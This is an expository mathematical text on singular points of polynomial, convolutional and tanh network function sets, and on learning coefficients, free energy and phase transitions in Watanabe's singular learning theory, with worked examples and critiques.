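A stratification can put a smooth point in a stratum of its own, so the singular points of the function set cannot be found from the strata alone. Algebraic geometers find these points by counting tangent directions.

### The tangent-space test

Suppose the polynomial equations F₁ = 0, …, F_s = 0 define a set, and every polynomial that vanishes on the set is a sum of polynomial multiples of the Fᵢ. A direction h is *tangent* at a point if a small step along it keeps every equation satisfied to first order, meaning ∇Fᵢ · h = 0 for every i. At most points, the number of independent tangent directions equals the dimension of the set. A point is singular if it has more independent tangent directions than that.

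Shahverdi and colleagues compare two curves, y² = x²(x + 1), which has a node at the origin, where it crosses itself, and y² = x³, which has a cusp, or sharp point, there. Both equations have zero gradient at the origin, so every direction in the plane is tangent, although a curve has only one dimension. The map t ↦ (t² − 1, t³ − t) from an earlier section traces the first curve, and its two velocities at the origin span the plane. The map t ↦ (t², t³) traces the second curve, and its velocity at the origin is zero, so its derivative gives none of these tangent directions.

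The velocity of any smooth path in the function set is a tangent direction. If the velocities at a function f span more dimensions than the function set has, f is a singular point. We can use this version of the test without knowing the equations that define the set, and we can combine velocities from different weight settings in the fibre over f.

The test by equations can disagree with the definition of a singular point as a place where the set is not a smooth manifold. For the curve y³ + 2x²y = x⁴, the gradient is zero at the origin, but the real points form a smooth curve there, close to y = x²/2. The test can also miss a singular point, as it does for the two cubing neurons of the previous section. Their function set ends at x³, so it is not a manifold there, but the test does not detect this because no non-trivial polynomial equation holds on the set. An excess of velocities is safer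 evidence, because the velocities at a point of a smooth k-dimensional manifold never span more than k dimensions.

Polynomial activations make the test usable because a finite list of coefficients then describes the network's function. Shahverdi and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem that only polynomial activations confine the functions of fully connected networks to a finite-dimensional space. In that space the function set satisfies polynomial equations, which computer algebra can sometimes find. The singular points satisfy polynomial equations too, so any limit of singular points that stays in the set is also singular. Proving that generic subnetworks are singular is therefore enough, because the other subnetworks are limits of generic ones.

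### A function set with one equation

Shahverdi and colleagues work out a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and the activation σ(z) = z³ + z². Its function has a cubic and a quadratic part, which we can write as

c₀x³ + 3c₁x²y + 3c₂xy² + c₃y³ + q₀x² + 2q₁xy + q₂y².

There are six weights and seven coefficients, and the function set has dimension six, so one equation describes it up to limits and inequalities. Up to a constant factor, the equation that they found by computer is det M = 0, where M is the matrix with rows

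(c₀, c₁, c₂), (c₁, c₂, c₃) and (q₀, q₁, q₂).

A neuron with outgoing weight a and incoming weights (s, t) contributes a times the product of the column (s, t, 1)ᵀ and the row (s², st, t²), which is a matrix of rank at most one. The sum of two such contributions is a 3×3 matrix of rank at most two, so its determinant is zero.

If one neuron is enough to compute the function, M has rank at most one and all its 2×2 subdeterminants vanish. The derivatives of det M are combinations of these subdeterminants, so its gradient is zero and the function is a singular point. Conversely, the nine equations that Shahverdi and colleagues obtain for the singular points set exactly these nine subdeterminants to zero.

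They conclude that the singular points are precisely the subnetworks, but this is true only if we include limits. The function

x² = 2σ(x) − ¼σ(2x)

gives a matrix of rank one, so it is singular. No single neuron computes it, because a neuron with a non-zero quadratic part also has a non-zero cubic part. But it is the limit of the one-neuron functions σ(εx)/ε² = εx³ + x² as ε approaches 0.

### Why an inactive neuron creates a singular point

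The general proof of Shahverdi and colleagues does not need the equations, because it counts velocities instead. Consider one input, two neurons without biases and

σ(z) = z + z² + z³ + z⁴ + z⁵.

The network has four weights, so its function set has dimension at most four. Let the first neuron compute σ(x), and let the second have incoming weight b and outgoing weight zero. Raising that outgoing weight to ε changes the function by εσ(bx), so σ(bx) is a velocity at σ(x).

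The value of b has no effect on the function while the neuron is inactive, so every b gives a velocity at the same function. The five velocities for b = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have coefficients (b, b², b³, b⁴, b⁵) and are linearly independent. The tangent space of a smooth four-dimensional manifold cannot contain five independent velocities, so σ(x) is a singular point.

The general theorem extends this to deep networks. An inactive neuron's input is w·h, where h is the vector of outputs from the active neurons in the previous layer and w is the vector of its incoming weights. Raising one of its outgoing weights changes the network's function at the rate λσ(w·h), where the polynomial λ describes how the change passes through the later layers. For generic subnetworks, λ is not zero. As w varies, the polynomials σ(w·z) in a free variable z span a space of dimension at least the number of non-zero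 coefficients of σ.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The number of non-zero coefficients of σ is larger than the dimension of the function set.
- The layer before the inactive neuron has no more active neurons than any earlier layer, including the input.
- Every layer keeps at least one active neuron.

The second assumption ensures that the values of h fill an open region as the input varies, so independent polynomials in z stay independent after we substitute h for z. It always holds for neurons in the first hidden layer, where h is the input itself. The theorem also covers duplicate neurons, since transferring the outgoing weights of the first to the second makes the first inactive without changing the function.

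The first assumption is very strong. A network with widths (784, 100, 10) and no biases has 79,400 weights. If its function set has that dimension, σ must have at least 79,401 non-zero coefficients to satisfy it. The activation z³ + z² shows that the assumption is not necessary, since it has only two non-zero coefficients and its function set has dimension six. Monomial activations have only one non-zero coefficient, but the same argument usually works for them when the network has one hidden layer and one output. The powers (w·x)ʳ span the space of all forms of degree r, so a subnetwork is singular unless the function set has the same dimension as that space.

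### Convolutional networks and attention

Convolutional networks have singular points for a different reason. Another example of Shahverdi and colleagues has five inputs, the activation σ(z) = z² + z and the function

d·σ(ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃) + e·σ(ax₃ + bx₄ + cx₅).

The filter (a, b, c), with outgoing weights (d, e), acts on two stretches of the input that overlap at x₃. If a = b = e = 0, the network computes d·σ(cx₃). The filter (c, 0, 0) with outgoing weights (0, d) gives the same function, because x₃ is the last entry of the first stretch and the first entry of the second.

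Both weight settings have Jacobian rank five, the number of weights. The velocities at the first setting are spanned by

σ(cx₃), x₁σ′(cx₃), x₂σ′(cx₃), x₃σ′(cx₃) and σ(cx₅),

and those at the second by

σ(cx₃), x₃σ′(cx₃), x₄σ′(cx₃), x₅σ′(cx₃) and σ(cx₁).

The lists share two entries, so together they span eight dimensions. This function is a node, where two smooth five-dimensional sheets of the function set cross.

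Setting only a, only a and b, or only e to zero does not produce a singular point if the other weights are non-zero, because no second weight setting gives the same function. For generic polynomial activations of high enough degree with σ(0) = 0, Shahverdi and colleagues proved that a function other than the zero function is singular exactly when zeros at the ends of its filters allow the filters to shift in ways that cancel across the layers. The same three researchers had already found nodes of this kind for monomial activations, up to rescaling of the filters (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks*).

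The Jacobian keeps full rank when some of a filter's weights are zero because, unless the whole filter is zero, its output still depends on the input and every weight still affects the function. In a fully connected network, the incoming weights of an inactive neuron may have no effect. This difference is smaller in practice, because the theorems cover only networks with one filter per layer. Practical networks have many channels, and a channel whose outgoing weights are all zero is inactive in the same way as a neuron.

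For a single attention layer without softmax, Henry and colleagues proved that a rank condition on the weights determines the singular points, as Graziani recounts in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026). This resembles the case of linear networks, because the attention scores depend on a product of two weight matrices. When the layer between them is narrow, the set of possible products has singular points where the rank drops.

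### Critical parameters of monomial networks

For monomial activations σ(z) = zʳ, there is also a complete description of the critical parameters, provided r is large. In June 2026 Kohn and colleagues proved that a weight setting is critical exactly when it is a subnetwork if

r > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1),

where L is the number of weight matrices and D is the largest width of any layer except the input. Here we assume at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer.

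It is easy to see that subnetworks are critical. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights do not affect the function. If two neurons are duplicates, changing either one moves the function in the same directions. Proving that nothing else lowers the rank is difficult.

Consider two inputs, three neurons and one output. The network computes a₁p₁ʳ + a₂p₂ʳ + a₃p₃ʳ, where pᵢ is the linear form that enters neuron i. If aᵢ changes by αᵢ and pᵢ by hᵢ, the function changes to first order by

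p₁ʳ⁻¹u₁ + p₂ʳ⁻¹u₂ + p₃ʳ⁻¹u₃, where uᵢ = αᵢpᵢ + r·aᵢhᵢ.

Suppose no aᵢ is zero and no two of the pᵢ are proportional. If uᵢ = 0, then hᵢ is a multiple of pᵢ, and the change only rescales neuron i. So the setting is critical only if the sum can vanish with some uᵢ ≠ 0.

Mason's theorem, the polynomial version of the *abc* conjecture, rules this out for large r. If three polynomials without a common factor sum to zero and are not all constant, the theorem says that each has degree smaller than the total number of distinct irreducible factors in the three, with each factor counted by its degree. Each term above has degree r and at most two distinct factors, pᵢ and uᵢ, so three terms have at most six and can sum to zero only if r ≤ 5. Common factors only lower this limit, and two terms alone cannot cancel if r ≥ 3. For r ≥ 6, the rescalings are therefore the only first-order changes that leave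 the function unchanged, and the rank is maximal.

Mason's theorem applies here because each uᵢ adds few distinct factors. The theorem used in an earlier section to prove uniqueness for monomial networks does not apply, because it covers only sums of exact r-th powers and the terms here have the extra factors uᵢ.

For more than three terms, Kohn and colleagues use a generalisation that multiplies the limit by the number of terms minus two. In deep networks the pᵢ are outputs of earlier layers and may share factors, but Kohn and colleagues show by induction on depth that two such outputs cannot share too much unless they are proportional. Each additional layer multiplies the bound by another D(D − 1). With D = 10, the bound is 810 for two weight matrices, 72,900 for three and about 6.6 million for four. The true thresholds may be much lower. For the three-neuron network above, the general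 bound is r ≥ 55, while the direct argument works for r ≥ 6.

### A singular point with every neuron in use

Shahverdi and colleagues left open whether subnetworks account for all singular points of fully connected networks with nonlinear polynomial activations. Graziani showed in 2026 that subnetworks do not account for all of them.

He requires that the function in a counterexample neither come from weights with an inactive or duplicate neuron or a weight matrix of less than maximal rank, nor be a limit of such functions. He calls a singular point that meets these conditions an *exceptional singularity*.

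His smallest example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two squaring neurons and two outputs. There are 12 weights and four rescalings, and the function set has dimension 8. Let

u = x² + y² and v = x² − y².

The network can compute the pair (u², v²) in three ways:

| Inputs to the first squares | Inputs to the second squares | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | u and v | u² and v² |
| x + y and x − y | u and 2xy | u² and u² − (2xy)² = v² |
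| x + iy and x − iy | v and xy | v² + 4(xy)² = u² and v² |

In the second row, for example, u is half the sum of (x + y)² and (x − y)², and 2xy is half their difference.

The three ways in the table are the only ones, up to reordering and rescaling. The outputs u² and v² are not proportional, so the output matrix must be invertible, and the two squares that enter it must be linear combinations of u² and v². Up to a constant factor, the only perfect squares among these combinations are u², v² and u² − v² = (2xy)². Each row of the table corresponds to a choice of two of these three squares, and each choice determines the first layer in the same way.

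The Jacobian has rank 8, the maximum, at all three kinds of weights, so no single weight setting gives any sign of a singular point. But different weights move the function in different directions. Starting from the second row, we can change 2xy to 2xy + εu by adjusting the second layer. The second output, u² − (2xy + εu)², then changes at the rate

−4xyu = −4x³y − 4xy³,

while the first output stays the same.

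The weights in the first row cannot produce this velocity. With those weights, every velocity of the second output is a multiple of u² plus a quadratic form times v = x² − y². The u² term contains neither x³y nor xy³, and in the product with v these two terms have opposite coefficients. The velocity above has equal coefficients, so it adds a ninth independent direction at (u², v²). The function set has dimension eight, so this point is singular. The first two rows use only real weights, so the real network's function set also crosses itself there.

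The last step is to exclude smaller networks and their limits. All the weight matrices are 2×2, so an inactive or duplicate neuron gives some matrix of rank at most one. The two outputs are then proportional, and limits of proportional pairs are proportional, but the outputs u² and v² are not proportional.

Graziani extends the construction to two consecutive squaring layers of equal width m inside a larger network. He checked 19 architectures in exact arithmetic, with m from 2 to 7. In each one, the velocities span 5m − 8 more dimensions than the function set has, regardless of the depth, the number of inputs and the activation degrees in the other layers. For m = 7 and two hidden layers, the velocities span 160 dimensions, while the function set has dimension 133. He has not proved that the excess is positive for every m.

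Exceptional singularities also occur in shallow networks. Angelini and Chiantini (2020) constructed a form of degree eight in three variables that is a sum of 14 eighth powers in two different ways. Graziani shows that this form is an exceptional singularity of the network with three inputs, 14 neurons, one output and σ(z) = z⁸.

### Cusps, nodes and missing weights

Graziani proved that every exceptional singularity of a fully connected network arises in at least one of three ways. To state them, we treat all reordered and rescaled copies of a weight setting as one point.

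- **Cusp:** some weight setting in the fibre is critical.
- **Node:** the fibre consists of separate pieces, as in the example above.
- **Failure of properness:** the weights can grow without limit, even after any rescaling, while the functions they give converge to the singular one.

The proof assumes that none of these happens. The fibre is then bounded, closed and connected. At each of its points the rank is maximal, so nearby weights give a smooth patch of functions. Neighbouring points of the fibre give the same patch, and because the fibre is connected, all its points do. There are no other functions nearby, because their weights would have to approach the fibre or run off to infinity. The function set near this point is therefore a single smooth patch.

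The crossing curve (t² − 1, t³ − t) gives an example of the third source if t = e^s − 1, where s ranges over the real numbers, so that t takes only values above −1. The curve still passes through the origin at t = 1, and it approaches the origin again as s goes to −∞. The fibre over the origin is a single point, and the map has full rank there, but the image near the origin consists of a smooth curve and a second branch that approaches the origin.

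These conditions do not always produce singular points. For example, the map w³ has a critical parameter but a smooth image. At a node, unlike at a cusp, local measures computed from the weights, such as the learning coefficient (next section), may look entirely regular. Subnetworks may influence training, and Graziani leaves open whether exceptional singularities do too.

All of Graziani's examples are nodes, and the known constructions need activations of low degree. The construction with squaring neurons relies on the identity u² − v² = (2xy)². For r ≥ 3, the polynomial version of Fermat's Last Theorem rules out a similar identity between r-th powers of polynomials without common factors. Graziani conjectures that, for every choice of widths, exceptional singularities disappear above some degree once we remove redundant linear layers and merge consecutive layers of width one.

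For networks with the same high degree in every layer, the results of Kohn and colleagues settle much of this conjecture. Their theorem on critical parameters excludes cusps. The uniqueness theorem for monomial networks, which they show holds for r > 4D(D − 1), excludes nodes. The remaining case is failure of properness, where weights that grow without limit would have to produce a second branch through a function that also has ordinary weights.

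We cannot exclude this possibility for the whole function set at once. In any fully connected network with at least two neurons in the last hidden layer, two equal neurons can cancel each other, and Graziani uses such cancellations to show that properness always fails at the zero function. For shallow networks with one output, he rules out exceptional singularities for two hidden neurons, for three if there are at least three inputs, and for four if there are at least four inputs and r > 3.

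### Beyond polynomial activations

Polynomials can approximate tanh or ReLU as closely as we like on any bounded range, but an approximation need not preserve singular points. For example, the cone ad − bc = 0 is singular at its tip, but changing the equation to ad − bc = ε, for any ε ≠ 0, makes the surface smooth everywhere.

Shahverdi and colleagues therefore offer an argument they call informal. If finitely many velocities are linearly independent, they should remain so after a small enough change to the activation. This suggests that their theorem holds for "almost all" activations in a suitable space of functions. Even with a full proof, we would not know whether tanh is an exception.

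In a network with one hidden layer, an inactive tanh neuron with incoming weight b gives the velocity tanh(bx). By the earlier pole argument, these functions are linearly independent for different positive b. An inactive ReLU neuron with a bias gives max(0, bx + c), which bends at x = −c/b, so different bend positions also give independent velocities. Both cases give infinitely many independent velocities, but the dimension of the function set cannot exceed the number of weights. Subnetworks of shallow tanh networks, and of shallow ReLU networks with biases, are therefore singular points.

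We can also use the poles to find the critical parameters of a shallow tanh network. Changing b moves the function a·tanh(bx) in the direction a·x/cosh²(bx). As the previous section showed, this direction grows faster near a pole than tanh(bx) does. If no neuron is inactive or a duplicate, we can therefore separate the neurons' contributions one at a time, starting with the largest |b|, so the Jacobian has full rank. The critical parameters are again exactly the subnetworks.

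Kohn and colleagues warn that this equivalence might not hold for ReLU, and it fails in deep ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar's regions of minimal weights, described earlier, give functions that need every neuron, but the set of these functions has dimension two less than the whole function set. The weights in these regions are critical even though they don't correspond to subnetworks, and they fill a region of positive volume.

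Graziani's example may have a counterpart in ReLU networks. Three weight settings produce Grillo and Montúfar's function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)), and they differ in which bends come from the first layer. If small weight changes around each setting move the function in sufficiently different directions, the function set also crosses itself at this function.

Kohn and colleagues list classifying the critical parameters of attention-based and residual networks as an open problem. The rank condition for attention covers a single layer without softmax. With softmax, the attention weights are ratios of exponentials, so the layer's function is no longer a polynomial.

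## The learning coefficient: measuring a singularity by volume

The maps w³ and ab both have Jacobian rank 0 where all their weights are zero, but w³ is much flatter there. The rank doesn't reflect this difference because it only counts the directions in which the function changes to first order. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead measures the volume of weight space that fits the data nearly as well as possible, and how fast this volume shrinks as we require a better fit.

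### Volume near the best weights

In Watanabe's theory, an unknown distribution q generates the data, and each weight setting w gives a distribution p(y | x, w) that may match q. We also choose a *prior* φ(w), a probability distribution over the weights that expresses how plausible we consider each setting before seeing data.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* K(w) measures how far the model is from the truth. It is the average of log q(y | x) − log p(y | x, w) over data from q, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. If the data come from a function f₀ with Gaussian noise of variance 1, then

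K(w) = ½ · average over x of ‖f_w(x) − f₀(x)‖².

The weights with K(w) = 0 then form the fibre over f₀. If no weights match q exactly, we subtract its minimum from K, so that K is zero at the best weights.

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights with K(w) < ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m is its *multiplicity*. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so a small λ means that many weights are nearly optimal. Constant factors in K do not affect λ or m, so the examples below leave them out.

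For a regular model with d weights, K looks like the bowl w₁² + … + w_d². The weights with K < ε form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, considers ten weights of which only eight appear in the sum of squares. The other two don't affect K, so λ = 8/2 = 4. In such cases, 2λ is the number of directions in which the fit gets worse.

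2λ need not be a whole number. If the network computes w³ and the true value is zero, then K = w⁶, so K < ε means |w| < ε^(1/6), which gives λ = 1/6 and 2λ = 1/3. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the condition K < ε allows every w between −0.1 and 0.1, while for K = w² it allows only those between −0.001 and 0.001.

For the linear network ab with true value zero, K = a²b². Suppose that the prior is uniform on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, and let δ = √ε. For a given a, the condition |ab| < δ limits |b| to δ/|a|, or does not limit it at all if |a| < δ. Averaging over a gives

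V(ε) = δ + δ·log(1/δ) = √ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The extra logarithm comes from the crossing at the origin. Near any other point of the two lines, K behaves like a single square, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

For the four-weight network uvᵀ, λ depends on the true matrix. If the true matrix has rank one, K rises quadratically in the three directions that change the function and stays at zero along the fibre, so λ = 3/2. If the true matrix is zero, K = |u|²|v|². When u and v are each uniformly distributed over a disc of radius 1, |u|² and |v|² are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The calculation for ab then gives V(ε) = ε(1 + log(1/ε)), so λ = 1 and m = 2.

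These volumes cover the whole fibre. Restricting the prior to a small neighbourhood of one weight setting gives a *local* learning coefficient. As *The Local Learning Coefficient* explains, the global λ is the smallest of the local coefficients at the best weights, because the slowest-shrinking volume dominates as ε goes to 0.

### Resolution of singularities

Most functions K are too complicated for direct volume calculations. Watanabe obtains λ from the *zeta function*

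ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

For K = w⁶ and a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the zeta function is 1/(6z + 1), which has a pole (becomes infinite) at z = −1/6. For a²b² it is 1/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order 2 at z = −1/2. In general, the largest pole is at z = −λ and has order m. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the volume law from this fact. A term ε^λ in the volume produces a pole at −λ, and each extra factor of log(1/ε) raises the pole's order by one.

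The zeta function is easy to compute if K is a product of powers, w₁^(2k₁)·…·w_d^(2k_d), and the prior density contains factors |w₁|^(h₁)·…·|w_d|^(h_d). The integral then splits into one integral per weight, with poles at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). So λ is the smallest of the numbers (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is how many of them equal this minimum.

In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable changes of coordinates can bring every analytic K into this form near each point. Such a change is a *resolution of singularities*. The basic step is a *blow-up*. For K = a² + b², set a = s and b = st, so that

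K = s²(1 + t²), with area element da db = |s| ds dt.

The factor 1 + t² is never zero, so it doesn't affect λ. The variable s has k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the value for a bowl in two dimensions. The new coordinate t gives the direction from which we approach the origin. Two lines that cross at the origin have different values of t, so the blow-up separates them.

A tanh network needs a slightly different substitution. Take the two-neuron network with outgoing weights 1 and 2, tanh(b₁x) + 2·tanh(b₂x), and let the true function be zero. Since tanh z ≈ z − z³/3 for small z, the term proportional to x vanishes when c = b₁ + 2b₂ is zero. What remains is about 2b³x³, where b = b₂. Up to constant factors,

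K ≈ c² + b⁶.

Setting c = b³t gives K = b⁶(1 + t²) with area element |b|³ db dt, so λ = (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3. Shirodkar's rule gives the same answer without a resolution. A direction in which K grows as the 2k-th power of distance contributes 1/(2k), and each ordinary quadratic direction contributes 1/2, so the total is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. The result is the same if the outgoing weights also vary, because the function stays zero as long as b₁ = b₂ = 0.

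Hironaka's theorem comes with an algorithm, but it is impractical for networks of realistic size. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a faster method for polynomials in two variables. The number of steps in this method grows at most with the square of the degree. For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights, as the next section describes.

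### The cost of complexity in Bayesian learning

After n examples, Bayesian learning multiplies the prior by the probability that each weight setting gives to the data, which yields the *posterior* distribution over weights. It then averages the predictions of all weight settings under this distribution instead of selecting a single setting.

The *free energy* F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, gives to the n examples. A lower value means that the model predicted the data better. Watanabe proved that

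F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term,

where L_n(w₀) is the average loss of the best weights w₀ on the data.

We can see where λ comes from by replacing the loss on the data with its expected value. The free energy then exceeds that of the best weights by the negative log of the integral of e^(−nK(w)) over the prior. Weights with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to this integral, while those with K below 1/n contribute nearly their full volume. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1).

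A similar argument gives the *generalisation error*, the expected divergence between the true distribution and the averaged prediction. The expected loss on the next example is the expected increase from F_n to F_{n+1}, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n. So if some weights match the truth exactly, the generalisation error is about

λ/n.

With 1,000 examples, the network uvᵀ has an error of about 0.0015 if the true matrix is non-zero and 0.001 if it is zero. A regular model with four weights would have an error of 0.002.

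According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), the theorems require a bounded set of weights, mild assumptions about the prior, and a log density ratio log(q/p) that is analytic in the weights. Tanh networks with Gaussian noise satisfy the analyticity condition, but ReLU networks do not satisfy it directly. Watanabe also requires the variance of the log density ratio to shrink at least as fast as K near the best weights. This variance condition holds whenever some weights match the true distribution, but it can fail if none do, and then the free energy may behave differently.

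The learning coefficient λ also depends on the prior. *Jeffreys' prior* is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, so it vanishes at singular weights. For the map w³ its density is proportional to w², which gives h = 2 and raises λ from 1/6 to (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2, the value for a regular model with one weight. Watanabe points out that this prior never gives a λ below d/2 in singular models. The advantage of a singular model therefore depends on using a prior that does not vanish in this way at the singular points.

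### Two objections to the λ/n law

The λ/n law describes predictions averaged over the posterior, whereas people usually train a network by gradient descent and keep a single weight setting. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent.

The difference can be large. Watanabe shows that the error of the single best-fitting weight setting depends on the largest random fluctuation over all the optimal weights. A larger set of optimal weights gives more ways to fit noise, so the redundancy that reduces the error of Bayesian averaging can increase the error of the best fit.

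Supporters of the theory reply that training with noisy gradients resembles sampling from a posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation but treats the number of examples and the length of training as separate quantities. In the AXRP interview, Murfet accepts that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. The resemblance suggests hypotheses to test on trained networks, but λ/n is not a prediction of their test error.

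The other objection is that classical learning theory already avoids the problem of redundant weights making parameter counts misleading. The *VC dimension* of a family of classifiers is the largest number of inputs the family can label in every possible way. This number depends only on which functions are in the family, so adding redundant weights does not change it.

This is a fair criticism of the claim that classical theory as a whole fails because of redundancy. It applies less to λ, which, unlike the VC dimension, depends on the true function. For uvᵀ, λ is 3/2 or 1 depending on the true matrix, even though the family of functions is the same. Bounds based on the VC dimension hold for every data distribution and every function in the family. If a network can fit any labels on its training inputs, its VC dimension is at least the number of those inputs, and the bound guarantees nothing.

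Critics can object that we cannot calculate λ in advance because we do not know the true function, and that a test set would measure the error directly. Watanabe's *widely applicable information criterion* partly answers these objections. It adds to the training loss a term for how much each example's log-probability varies over the posterior. On average, the result matches the loss on new data up to terms smaller than 1/n, and computing it does not require λ, the true function or a test set.

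On a single data set, though, the criterion tends to underestimate the excess loss on new data when that excess is unusually large. This is because the true excess and the estimated excess, which is the criterion minus the best weights' loss on the training data, add up to about 2λ/n.

### When a simple solution gives way to a complex one

The free energy also lets us compare different parts of weight space. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, divides the weights into regions, each with its own λ and best loss. The posterior concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy.

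Suppose that the best weights in region A have K = 0.01 and λ = 5, while those in region B match the truth exactly but have λ = 20. Leaving out the loss they share and the smaller terms, their free energies are

F_A = 0.01n + 5 log n and F_B = 20 log n.

| Examples n | F_A | F_B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.5 | 138.2 |
| 10,000 | 146.1 | 184.2 |
| 14,400 | 191.9 | 191.5 |
| 20,000 | 249.5 | 198.1 |
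| 100,000 | 1,057.6 | 230.3 |

With 1,000 examples, nearly all the posterior probability is in the less accurate region A. A's lower accuracy raises F_A by an amount proportional to n, while B's extra complexity raises F_B by only 15 log n, so B becomes more probable at about 14,400 examples. The ratio of A's probability to B's is e^(F_B − F_A), so A's share falls from 99% to 1% within about 1,000 examples. Watanabe calls such a jump a *phase transition*. Chance variation in the data can shift it, here by around 2,000 examples if the noise is Gaussian.

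The jump comes later than would be best for prediction. Used alone, A would have an error of about 0.01 + 5/n and B an error of about 20/n, so B predicts better beyond 1,500 examples. But the free energy adds up the losses on all the examples so far, each predicted from those before it. B's free energy therefore becomes lower only after its better later predictions offset its larger early losses. Watanabe notes more generally that the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation error.

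Some critics argue that all of this restates a familiar simplicity bias in harder language. If many weight settings produce a function, a random search is more likely to find it, and such functions tend to be simple. This argument only needs a count of weights at finite precision, not algebraic geometry. For example, if we treat outputs smaller than 0.0005 in absolute value as zero, w³ counts as zero for |w| < 0.079, but w only for |w| < 0.0005. The map with the wider range, w³, also has the smaller learning coefficient, 1/6 compared with 1/2 for w.

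The critics are right that λ measures the same kind of volume. The theory adds the rate at which that volume changes with precision, and therefore with the amount of data. We could not learn from a count at one fixed precision that B overtakes A at about 14,400 examples. *Math for AI safety* also points out that simplicity here means a smaller λ, not necessarily fewer parameters. The maps w and w³ each have one weight and produce the same set of functions, but they differ in λ at zero.

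The theory also distinguishes between weights that give the same function, though the distinction is not always useful. For ab, the small square where |a| and |b| are below 0.1 covers 1% of weight space but contains 55% of the weights with |ab| < 10⁻⁴ and 84% of those with |ab| < 10⁻¹². The posterior therefore concentrates slowly around the crossing point. But all these weights compute nearly the same function, so the concentration has little effect on predictions.

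A more serious difficulty is that λ describes the limit of unlimited data. Consider

K = w⁶ + 10⁻⁶w².

Very close to zero, the quadratic term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and the model is formally regular. But the two terms are equal at |w| ≈ 0.03, where each is about 10⁻⁹. Until n approaches a billion, the volume shrinks almost as it does for w⁶, and a coefficient near 1/6 would describe learning better than the exact value of 1/2. Nearly singular weights can therefore matter as much as singular ones, and the exact λ can be irrelevant at realistic amounts of data.

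The smaller terms cause a similar problem for phase transitions. Murfet says in the interview that these terms are unknown in general, so experiments are needed to determine whether a jump predicted by the formula occurs in a real system.

### Exact values for linear networks

Linear networks are the main family for which we know λ exactly. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe solved the case of two weight matrices in 2005, and Aoyagi later extended the result to any depth. For two matrices, let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the widths and r the rank of the true matrix, and subtract r from the widths to get p, s and t. If none of these is larger than the sum of the other two, the formula becomes

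λ = r(d₀ + d₂ − r)/2 + (2ps + 2pt + 2st − p² − s² − t²)/8,

plus 1/8 if p + s + t is odd. In that odd case m = 2, and otherwise m = 1. If one of the three is larger than the sum of the others, half the product of the two smaller ones replaces everything after the first term.

For the 3-2-3 network and a true matrix of rank 1, the reduced widths are 2, 1 and 2. This gives λ = 5/2 + 7/8 + 1/8 = 7/2. The other ranks give:

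| True 3×3 matrix | Largest dimension in the fibre | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| rank 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| rank 1 | 5 | 7/2 | 2 |
| zero | 7 | 5/2 | 1 |

The network has 12 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 6. A true matrix of lower rank has a larger fibre and a smaller λ, so the network needs fewer examples to learn it to a given accuracy.

In each row of the table, λ is also half the *codimension* of the fibre, which is the number of weights minus the largest dimension in the fibre. For the zero matrix this is (12 − 7)/2 = 5/2. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* proves this simpler rule for linear networks of every depth. It also proves that for the zero matrix, reordering the widths does not change the codimension. For example, networks with widths (3, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 3) have 12 and 15 weights, but λ is 5/2 for both.

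Linear networks are "mildly singular" in the sense that λ equals half the codimension, which is only an upper bound for other models. The tanh network above is more severely singular. Near the weights with outgoing values 1 and 2 and both incoming weights zero, the fibre over the zero function is a plane in four-dimensional weight space. Half its codimension is 1, but λ is 2/3 because K rises only like a sixth power in one direction.

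Aoyagi (2025) proved in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* that biases in a linear network add half the number of outputs to λ, however many layers have them. Together, the biases only shift the output by a constant vector, so they contribute one quadratic direction per output. The same paper extends the analysis to ReLU networks by dividing the inputs into regions where each neuron is either always on or always off.

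Few exact values are known for other nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds for networks with one hidden layer. The local coefficient at any point of the fibre is an upper bound on the global λ, but the bound from a smooth point can be far too high if the local coefficient is smallest at a singular point.

### How λ relates to the Jacobian rank

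If the Jacobian has the same rank r throughout a small region around w, the constant rank theorem lets us choose coordinates there so that the function depends on only r of them. K then behaves like a sum of r squares, so the local learning coefficient λ is r/2. For typical weights, λ is therefore half the dimension of the function set.

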